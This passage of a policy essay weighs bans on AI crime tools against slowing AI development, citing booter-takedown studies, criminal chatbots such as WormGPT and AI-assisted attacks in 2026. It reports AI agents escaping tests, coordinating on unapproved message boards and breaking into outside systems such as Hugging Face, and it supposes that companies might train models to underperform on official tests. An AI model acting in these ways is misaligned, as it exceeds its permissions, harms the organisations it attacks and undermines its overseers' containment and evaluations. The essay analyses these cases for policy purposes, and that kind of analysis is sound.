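log(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + seasonal effects + β × D

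where a is a constant, b is the underlying growth, and D is 1 during the weeks after a police action and 0 otherwise. The action multiplies the number of attacks by e^β. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, which means 32% fewer attacks than expected.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
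| Sentencing of a man involved in vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of the makers of the Mirai botnet and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them to events, so a match could be a coincidence. Several other arrests and sentences had no visible effect. But the pattern across countries makes coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the US and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, where booter customers have less to fear from Western police. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, apparently in revenge.

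In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues independently studied the December 2018 operation using traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary fall, and one of the booters soon returned under a new domain.

The longest effect in the table followed the cheapest action, a phone call from an FBI agent to the owner of HackForums, after which the forum closed its booter section. This is encouraging for a ban on crime tools, because sellers need somewhere to advertise, and a forum's owner is often easier to find than the sellers.

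Vu and colleagues examined the campaign of 2022 and 2023 with four separate sets of data. The modelled falls below come from converting their coefficients in the same way:

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| Alerts from customers of the company Netscout, for the type of attack booters mostly use | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
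| Booters' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

All four show a fall in attacks, but its size is very uncertain. Some of it may be due to Christmas, since the Hopscotch decoys also recorded a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Attacks were back to their earlier level within about six weeks. The second wave of seizures, in May 2023, had no clear effect in any of the data.

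Counting closed websites would have made the takedowns look much more successful. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Yet the attacks recovered, so customers must have found other suppliers or other methods. In the second wave, all 11 booters returned, after a median of 42 hours.

These results suggest that the earlier invented example was too optimistic in assuming that a ban prevents half the harm from crime tools. A fall of 32% for 10 weeks is about 6% of a year's attacks. In the example, the ban had to prevent more than 5 of 80 units of harm, also about 6%, to be worth having. One operation a year on the scale of December 2018 would therefore roughly reach that threshold, if AI crime tools recover as fast as booters did and harm is proportional to the number of attacks. To do better,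 the police would have to act several times a year, and the failure of the second wave suggests that repeated takedowns may work less well.

Running a booter was already illegal in most countries, so the studies measure the effect of enforcement, not of passing a law. Nobody knows how many more booters there would have been if running one had been legal.

Deterring customers may be better value for money than closing sites. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts that told British users searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while attacks on the US grew faster than before. The two countries' attack numbers had previously moved together, so this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of Britain alone. Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting, but Vu and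 colleagues say the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

In the later campaign the NCA also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week or so. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that their larger purpose was to undermine trust, since any new booter might belong to the police. Forum posts after the campaign showed more fear of arrest than posts from five years earlier. The same tactic should work with chatbots, because customers have to type their plans into a system that someone else runs.

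### Cobalt Strike and nude-image apps

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to control computers they have broken into. Ransomware gangs have used unauthorised copies of it for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, obtained a US court order with Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations against servers running such copies. In June 2024, police forces led by the UK's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies in 27 countries, and the companies took down 593 of them. Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

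If the figure is right, the campaign did far better than the ones against booters, and lawful testers kept their tool. Fortra had the advantage of being able to recognise its own software, vet new buyers and keep up the pressure for two years instead of acting once. But the 80% figure comes from Fortra's own count of copies of its product. That count would also fall if criminals hid their copies better or moved to another program, such as the free testing tool Sliver. The figure also doesn't measure how many break-ins the campaign prevented.

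The data on nude-image apps are even weaker. The 16 websites that San Francisco's city attorney sued in August 2024 had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or no longer available in California. A month later, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 such websites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

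The figures of 33 million visits a month and 18.5 million visitors a month do not show that traffic fell, because one visitor may make many visits and the two figures cover different lists of websites. A better study would compare websites that were sued with similar ones that were not, separately for California and other places. The British and EU bans on nudification tools are too recent to have shown a lasting effect.

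### Criminal chatbots since WormGPT

The market for AI crime tools became widely known in the summer of 2023, when a seller on HackForums offered a chatbot called WormGPT for about €60 to €100 a month. It was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and the seller claimed to have trained it on data about malicious software. A rival called FraudGPT soon appeared at $200 a month. WormGPT had lasted about two months when it closed that August, after journalists had identified its maker.

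Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral AI's Mixtral. Both sellers seemed to have added little more than instructions to ignore the models' safeguards. Later that year another version, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. The lower price suggests that supply was plentiful, but an advertised price doesn't prove that anyone paid it, and some sellers of criminal chatbots cheat their customers.

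Police need to know whether a tool is purpose-built or resells access to an ordinary model. Someone who has altered an open-weight model can move it to another server after a takedown, but a seller who resells Grok or Claude depends on an account that the AI company can close. Researchers at Indiana University studied 212 malicious AI services from 2023 and identified eight underlying models, several of them ordinary commercial ones. One AI company could therefore disrupt many sellers at once.

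Something similar happened with booters, some of which resold attacks from larger ones. The closure of Webstresser seems to have put several smaller booters out of business. After the December 2022 seizures, automated requests from resellers to the seized booters fell by about 80% within a week. But a chatbot seller can open a new account or switch to an open-weight model, and customers may not notice.

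Criminals can also use ordinary AI products directly instead of buying from the sellers. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one person had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Its September 2026 report covers a wider range of users. As summarised in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026), it describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and people linked to ShinyHunters, a gang known for stealing data and demanding money.

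Reports like these are the best evidence of what criminals do with commercial models, but they cover only the people a company caught and chose to write about. A rise in reported cases may mean more crime or better detection. Europol warned in its March 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was making crime easier to expand and harder to detect, but such a warning doesn't give a regulator a number to track. Studies of forums have the opposite bias from company reports, because they capture what people advertise and boast about and miss anyone who quietly uses an ordinary assistant.

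### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the tools causing most concern were free testing agents rather than criminal chatbots. One of these, ARTEX, uses language models to test the security of networks. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, after security companies had linked it to break-ins by state-aligned attackers. The Hacker News (2026), in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, reports that researchers at the security company Intezer counted 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, and that 90% of them first appeared after the removal. New pages rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

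An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and by late November people had made more than 6,900 copies of it. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) still described ARTEX as free on November 23.

The removal probably didn't cause this growth. Reports of the attacks were drawing attention to ARTEX at the same time, and there is no comparison group. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a control page twice if the page changed address, and many of the pages belong to researchers and professional testers. Half of the pages were reachable for no more than about eight days. But the figures show that removing the original was not enough to stop a free tool from spreading.

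In September, the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, another free agent made for authorised testing. It withdrew the free version in late November because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reported that people had already made over 1,300 copies, some of which were still available. ThreatBook replaced the free version with a product called CyberStrikeAI Pro. If ThreatBook vets the buyers, it could control the new product the way Fortra controls Cobalt Strike, but the old copies will remain.

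One attacker used both agents. Microsoft investigated a break-in at an internet provider where the attacker reached subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first recorded command. The attacker later planted hidden access programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. The compromised machines had been communicating with a server that ran CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. In November the attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified ARTEX called Hounded. The switch looks like displacement, but ThreatBook withdrew its tool only at the end of that month, so the withdrawal may not have caused it.

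The best-known events of the autumn involved the programming language PHP. It runs about 70% of websites, the technology writer Azeem Azhar told Krugman (2026) in *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*. On October 21, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server. Researchers had used AI to turn the flaws into working attacks. Operators around the world took websites offline that day, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that they did so as a precaution, so the outages are not evidence of hacking. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted.

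In one of the real attacks that followed, on October 25, an attacker used the PHP flaws and one in the Linux operating system to take control of 25 servers in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls (devices that protect networks), found the software version of about 5,000, and narrowed these to 240 targets. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream suspects a China-linked group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that Dream found Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with aiscan, a hacking program set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Nobody has shown which model was used for which part of the attack.

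Another case shows how unreliable early reports can be. Palo Alto Networks first said that an attacker had exploited the PHP flaws to enter a European government agency and had then apparently used an AI agent to look for passwords. It later withdrew the link to the PHP flaws because it could not confirm how the attacker got in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) includes both versions. A regulator who had entered the case in a database in October would have had to correct the entry within days.

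Ordinary criminals used the same kinds of tools. In October a profit-seeking group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial organisations, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). That month the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within a year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). CrowdStrike's most striking example, however, was an experienced hacker who used open-source AI tools to break into three organisations in five days (*Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go*).

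The amended clause would have done little about this, because ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are testing tools. It would cover someone who adapts ARTEX for crime and offers it to others, but the attacker at the internet provider didn't need such a seller. A legislature could extend the ban to free testing agents, but that would take them from many of the testers and researchers behind those 8,427 control pages, and attackers would still have their copies.

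### State-backed attackers

A regulator should count state-backed attackers separately, because a ban on crime tools is not designed to stop them. Their governments will not prosecute or extradite them, and they can afford to build their own tools. If their attacks increased in the year after a ban, the total number of attacks might rise even though the ban had reduced ordinary crime.

The two groups are hard to separate when they use the same software. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have misused ARTEX. Four have names ending in "Typhoon" or "Sleet", which Microsoft uses for Chinese and North Korean groups. Another is Storm-3358, the group attacking financial organisations. Microsoft is more likely to track and name a persistent foreign group than a teenager, so the list doesn't show that states account for most misuse of ARTEX.

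State and criminal motives also overlap. North Korean groups steal money for their government, so a bank theft may be a state operation. Attribution is often tentative. For example, the security company CYFIRMA has only moderate confidence that a North Korean group was behind a campaign that searched for vulnerable PHP servers. It seems best to keep a third category for unknown attackers instead of classifying every case as state or criminal.

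For state-backed attacks, a ban matters less than policies such as sanctions, faster repairs and restricted access that lets defenders use the strongest models first. A ban might make free tools slightly harder for states to find, but this would only slightly inconvenience a government with its own programmers.

### What a regulator should measure

Nobody can judge a ban from a single number, and most of the obvious ones are misleading on their own:

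| Measure | Sign that the ban is working | What the data can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a month's access to a crime tool | It rises | Whether customers pay it, or use free tools instead |
| Number of tools that work in a test purchase | It falls | Sales in private groups |
| Time until a closed tool or a similar one is available | It lengthens | Whether the old customers return |
| Copies of a tool running on the internet | They fall | Who runs them, and how many others are hidden |
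| Accounts that AI companies close for cybercrime | None, because both more crime and better detection raise the number | Criminals whom the companies miss |
| Attacks that decoys and security companies record | They fall for longer than a few weeks | Usually, whether the attacker used AI |
| Victims' losses | They fall relative to places without a ban | Losses that victims don't report, and which tool caused them |

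Losses matter most, but they are the hardest to connect to a ban. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime in 2024. Most of these losses came from fraud, and a victim who receives a convincing fake invoice seldom knows whether a person or a model wrote it. The price and availability of banned tools respond faster and are easier to link to enforcement. A regulator could therefore use them to see whether the ban affects the market, and use attacks and losses to see whether it reduces harm.

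The booter studies contain examples of several forms of displacement. Customers moved to other sellers, and after December 2018 one surviving booter held about 60% of the market. Sellers moved their domains out of the US. Attackers also seem to have switched from bouncing traffic off other people's machines to sending it directly from hijacked computers, a method the decoys can't detect. After the takedown of an AI tool, a regulator should also look for renamed copies, like Hounded, and for an increase in criminal requests to ordinary assistants.

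A regulator can estimate how much of a ban's effect is lost to displacement, as attackers switch to other AI tools. Suppose criminal chatbots play a part in 400 attacks a month before a ban and 100 afterwards, while attacks with other AI tools rise from 1,000 to 1,200 when the trend would have kept them at 1,000. The ban has removed 300 attacks with criminal chatbots but added 200 with other tools, so displacement has cancelled two thirds of the effect, and the true reduction is 100 attacks a month. A regulator that counted only criminal chatbots would report three times the true reduction. In practice the estimate would be rough, because investigators often can't tell which tool an attacker used.

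Measurement should begin before the ban does. The weekly checks on booters were useful because they had begun more than a year before the police acted, so the researchers could separate the effect of the police action from growth and seasonal changes around Christmas. A regulator also needs a comparison, such as a neighbouring country without a ban, or crime tools that the police have not yet targeted. If the police can't close every seller at once, they could choose at random which of several similar sellers to close first.

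Even good data may not reveal a small effect. The Hopscotch estimate for December 2022 was a fall of 39%, but the data were consistent with a fall of anywhere from 3% to 62%. A ban that reduced attacks by 6% could be worth having and still not show up in one year of such figures. Legislators should therefore decide in advance how long to wait and how large an effect would justify keeping the law, and be cautious about treating an unclear result as proof that the ban failed.

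## Deciding whether slowing down is still needed

Even a successful ban on crime tools would not prevent some harms, and slowing down would not help with all of these, since many criminals already have models that are good enough. A slowdown is better suited to unintended harms that get worse as models become more capable. Until 2026, these harms were mostly hypothetical.

### Break-ins without a criminal

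The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which two METR staff members and a contractor investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board the company had not approved. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

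OpenAI's agents also used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, as Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude when it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it disclosed them on July 30. The scan missed some transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner.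 Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet.

Similarly, one of Meta's models hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

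The amended clause would cover none of these cases. The developers were not making tools mainly for crime or supplying the models to anyone they knew to be a criminal, and they were testing security in good faith, which the clause protects. Older hacking laws might cover these cases. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The court may have to decide whether a company is responsible when its software breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

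Some of the break-ins happened because someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake, which let Anthropic's and Meta's models reach outside systems. Companies can easily check for this before every test. A government could require such checks, along with complete records and prompt warnings to victims, without slowing AI development or banning any application.

But better containment would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three break-ins and a fifth case partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the fifth case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute and Anthropic had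 both turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as testers normally do, so the released versions are probably less likely to behave this way. Still, many customers want agents that work on the internet, and companies can't isolate those agents from it.

OpenAI's agents are the most worrying case because they escaped on their own. Containment depends on its builders being better than the model at finding holes in it. If models improve faster than containment, a slowdown gives the builders time to catch up.

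### Whether European law covers a test

The European Union was the first to ask whether its AI law applies to such break-ins. In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January, though the Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

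The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute as Euronews reported it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

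Two other readings of the Act would narrow the exemption, but neither clearly settles the matter. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if the company never sells it. This would cover a model that OpenAI's staff were already using for their work, but perhaps not one that was only being tested. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval, a description that does not fit well with a test that reaches the real world by accident.

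Scannell seems to have the better reading of the exemption. The official's reading is closer to what the public would want, but it would let the Commission act only after an escape. To prevent the next escape, a regulator would need to inspect the test environment beforehand. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would let the Commission address conduct before the escape. A new law could avoid the dispute by exempting tests from the rules on finished products but not from a duty to contain the model.

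### How far AI gets while legislators work

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so it is not surprising that the drafters had not thought of escaping agents. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

AI now changes much faster than it did in 2021. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that the length of task models can complete, in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, task length grows over m months by a factor of

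2^(m / 3.6)

A law that takes 24 months spans about 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. A model that could do eight-hour tasks when the first draft appeared could do 800-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work, when the law took effect. The last column shows what would happen if a slowdown halved the pace:

| Legislative step | Growth at the present pace | Growth at half the pace |
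|---|---|---|
| 5 months, roughly what the EU's bans on nude and child abuse images took from adoption to effect | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 24 months, for an ordinary law | 100 times | 10 times |
| 48 months, roughly what correcting the export controls on intrusion software took | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The figure of 10,000 is not a reliable forecast, since few trends continue unchanged for 13 doublings. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and a hundredfold increase in task length does not mean a hundredfold increase in harm. But even half as many doublings would produce a very different technology from the one legislators had debated.

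How quickly AI progress makes a law outdated depends on the type of law. A ban based on the seller's purpose can last a long time. Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code dates from 2007, and its purpose test still makes sense for a criminal chatbot. Rules that contain a test score, a list of risks or a standard for safeguards go out of date much sooner. The speed of AI development is therefore a weak argument for replacing a ban on crime tools with a slowdown, though it is a strong reason to expect that legislators will be late with the rules on developers.

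They could partly solve this by letting an agency update the details. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that passing a bill may take longer than a model generation, and that oversight through quarterly reports may miss problems that arise between them. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by nearly 80% in three months. An agency with its own staff inside the companies would learn of problems sooner, but it would still need time to write a rule and hear objections.

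### What a pacing regulator would measure

Pacing is also hard to define and enforce, and legislators should examine pacing proposals as critically as they would a ban. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and divides the proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

An input limit restricts the resources companies put into making AI better. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. The government would cap the share of computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven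 by AI research on AI) by a year.

Computing power is easy to count, but Leicht thinks companies could game limits on it fairly easily. For example, a company might record an experiment as customer service or safety research. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing power today and the government forbids training runs that large. After two years, the same model would take 11 units at the low estimate and 0.03 at the high one. The government would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods.

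A safety gate requires a company to meet a safety standard before it goes further, so it measures something close to the actual concern. But Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is too risky are unavoidable because people know so little about assessing such risks, and he would rather cap computing power for research. A gate's effect on pace is also unpredictable, since it slows nothing if companies pass easily and becomes a pause if nobody can prove that a model is safe.

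Speed limits cap progress over a given period, so they require a way to measure it. A company that wanted to stay under the limit might train its models to do badly on the official test. Amodei's waiting period avoids measuring speed directly, but someone must still decide whether a new model is "significantly" better than earlier ones. A company could make ten small improvements and call none of them significant. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay from a 60-to-90-day wait generously assumes that every small improvement would trigger the wait, so the real delay could well be shorter.

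Leicht would combine all three kinds of limit in sequence. This makes sense because a company that got around one limit would still face the others, but lawyers would also have three sets of definitions to dispute.

A permanent prohibition also has to define superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar's definition may already cover existing models. Barnett instead refers to "catastrophically dangerous" systems, meaning those that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. This is closer to what people fear, but it's very broad. A model that programs well might count because it speeds up AI research. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system is capable enough to set off such a development by itself, and that we may discover a threshold only after crossing it.

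Defining superintelligence in order to ban it raises the same problem as defining crime tools. A numerical threshold is clear but often covers the wrong systems, while a definition based on danger would cover the right ones but may be impossible to apply. Slowing down avoids this problem because a cap on research computing or a waiting period can be written without defining superintelligence.

### Whether rivals would comply

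A US law can bind the American companies, which lead the field, but it can't bind China. This is the most common objection to slowing down. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether the US can do it without falling behind China. Parrack concludes that it can, because the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a lead of a few months in research.

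Parrack estimates that a leading US company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. It could cut its research computing by about 70% and still match the Chinese company's research speed. The computing power left over would run AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the military. If China's total computing power is 1 and the American total is 9, and each country spends 0.5 on research, the US has 8.5 left and China has 0.5, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, the US would still have 14 times as much left, so Parrack's argument doesn't depend on the companies sharing their work.

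But this argument depends on keeping chips away from China and on the two countries' models staying about equally capable. Nine defenders for every attacker help much less if the attacker's model finds flaws that the defenders' models cannot. Parrack also warns that the American lead is of little use if China can steal the models. Parrack would use the slowdown to improve security.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less to steal and weaker American models to imitate. This is plausible while the Chinese companies are behind, but they would no longer need to copy once they caught up.

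Lifland is less optimistic about the US slowing down alone. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the US would need an agreement with China. If China refused and raced ahead, Lifland thinks the US should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Parrack and Lifland could both be right, because they have different lengths of slowdown in mind. A lead of a few months leaves room for a two-month delay but not a five-year one, even if the US has nine times the computing power, unless China slows down too.

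Barnett describes how countries might check such an agreement. They would move large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory, and forbid training runs above a set size. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in a few large data centres, which would make this easier. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their mutual distrust. Military data centres would probably be the hardest to check, because a country that refuses inspections may be hiding an AI project or just its army's secrets.

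### What a slowdown costs

Most pacing proposals would let people keep using existing models but would delay better ones, which matters a great deal to someone waiting for a medical treatment. How much people lose by waiting depends on how long the delay lasts and how much benefit the next models would add. Nobody has a good estimate of that benefit.

It would be safer to assume that a worthwhile slowdown requires a real sacrifice. Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow development at all, because rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But in Lifland's modelling, delaying a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If that is right, OpenAI's setbacks probably delayed its progress only slightly, and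 avoiding them would save little time.

A cap on research would also shift computing power towards serving customers, which should make existing models cheaper to use. That would help the hospital, but it would also help the criminal gang, since both are customers. A government that adopted such a cap would therefore have a greater need to ban criminal uses.

Leicht thinks a complete pause would be a mistake because developers might resume in a worse position, but that even people who want rapid progress could support pacing. If AI moves so fast that politicians panic, they may shut down a company or take control of the industry, and a planned slowdown could prevent that. This argument is speculative, but legislators usually write better laws in advance than in the week after a disaster.

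### Is stopping AI easier than limiting its uses?

Some people who want to stop AI argue that a complete stop would be easier to enforce than rules about how AI is used. Suppose the US and China agreed to allow AI for medicine but not for weapons. Inspectors would have to know what every large data centre was doing, and the two governments would have to keep agreeing on which new uses to allow. Either could break the agreement in days by using its permitted models for forbidden work. If neither country had any AI chips or the factories to make them, cheating would take years and the other side would have time to respond.

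This argument is strong for agreements between rival countries about the most powerful systems. But it compares only how easy the rules would be to enforce once governments had accepted them. Persuading governments to dismantle the chip industry would be far harder than persuading them to ban criminal chatbots, and dismantling it would also end AI for medicine. The ban on chemical weapons, which supporters sometimes cite as a successful prohibition, depends on purpose, much as a rule about uses does.

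The argument for slowing down is wrong for cybercrime tools, because a gang that attacks hospitals may already have an open-weight model on its own computer. Closing every chip factory would not remove that model, and only a law against supplying or using such tools would apply to the gang.

Preventing a model from being trained is easier than controlling it afterwards. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, whereas running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a government that wanted to delete a dangerous model could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. So if a future model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, governments should try to prevent its training. For models that already exist, governments can do little except limit their uses.

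### Banning AI from AI research

A limit on automated AI research forbids or restricts the use of AI for a named purpose, as other application bans do, but it also slows all frontier development because companies increasingly rely on AI to build their next models. This makes it the only kind of application ban that could replace a separate policy for slowing down.

Such a ban would avoid most of the problems with enforcing a ban on crime tools, because only a few companies can do frontier AI research. These companies are easy to find, have a lot to lose, and have employees who might report them. They also cannot quickly move a data centre to another country.

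It is hard to decide where to draw the line. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model might build its successor, which might build another, without any person intervening or understanding the result. Nearly everyone who wants a limit would forbid models from building their successors in this way, but hardly anyone would forbid the routine jobs, because a model that writes software for customers can write the same software for its developer.

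A rule could depend on how much people are involved, but a researcher could count as involved while approving a thousand changes a day without reading them. It could instead impose a waiting period based on the model's age, which is easier to check because a company knows when it finished training. Or it could cap the computing power that AI agents use for research, which auditors could measure if they could tell research from other programming. The waiting period seems the best place to start, despite its modest effect, because an agency could lengthen it without redefining the offence.

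Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research, and that governments could enforce them partly by interviewing researchers, since few people can advance the frontier. Keeping track of those people will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves, so governments also have a reason to act early.

### Monitoring that serves both

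Barnett claims that steering AI or slowing it down requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. A government that forbids companies to train models on hacking tasks has to see what they are training, and so does one that limits the size of training runs. Barnett makes an exception for rules that rely on liability or on companies' own reports. A ban on crime tools is largely another exception, because the evidence comes from test purchases and hosting companies. The overlap is mainly between slowing down and regulating capabilities:

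| Monitoring | For a ban on crime tools | For a rule about capabilities | For a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test purchases and hosting records | Essential | No use | No use |
| Reports of misuse and break-ins | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Of some use, if they see how a company handles criminal accounts | Essential | Essential for safety gates and waiting periods |
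| Audited figures on computing power | No use | Of some use | Essential for input limits |
| Tracking of AI chips | No use | Useful if developers might train in secret | Essential for a long international slowdown |

Legislators who can't agree on whether to steer or slow AI could still agree to pay for evaluators and incident reports. Anthropic missed its fourth break-in for seven months and found it while preparing records for outsiders, which suggests that outside scrutiny might help uncover missed incidents. Tracking chips is a bigger step, but Barnett points out that it gets harder as chips spread, so a government that waits for certainty may wait too long.

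A slowdown may also give a government time to choose a direction before general-purpose models get further ahead of narrow tools. It would help narrow tools catch up only if it exempted them. Barnett's proposal could exempt them, since it would allow some training for narrow, safe purposes. A simple cap on research would not exempt them, and might just lead companies to sell more of the general-purpose models they already have.

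Delay does little good if nobody uses it. Larsen and Dean think their cap might gain a year, which would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. A legislature should therefore decide what the delay is for, such as better containment, repairs to hospital software or a treaty, and then check whether the delay is long enough to complete that work.

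### A decision procedure

A government could decide between a ban, a slowdown and both by asking these questions in order:

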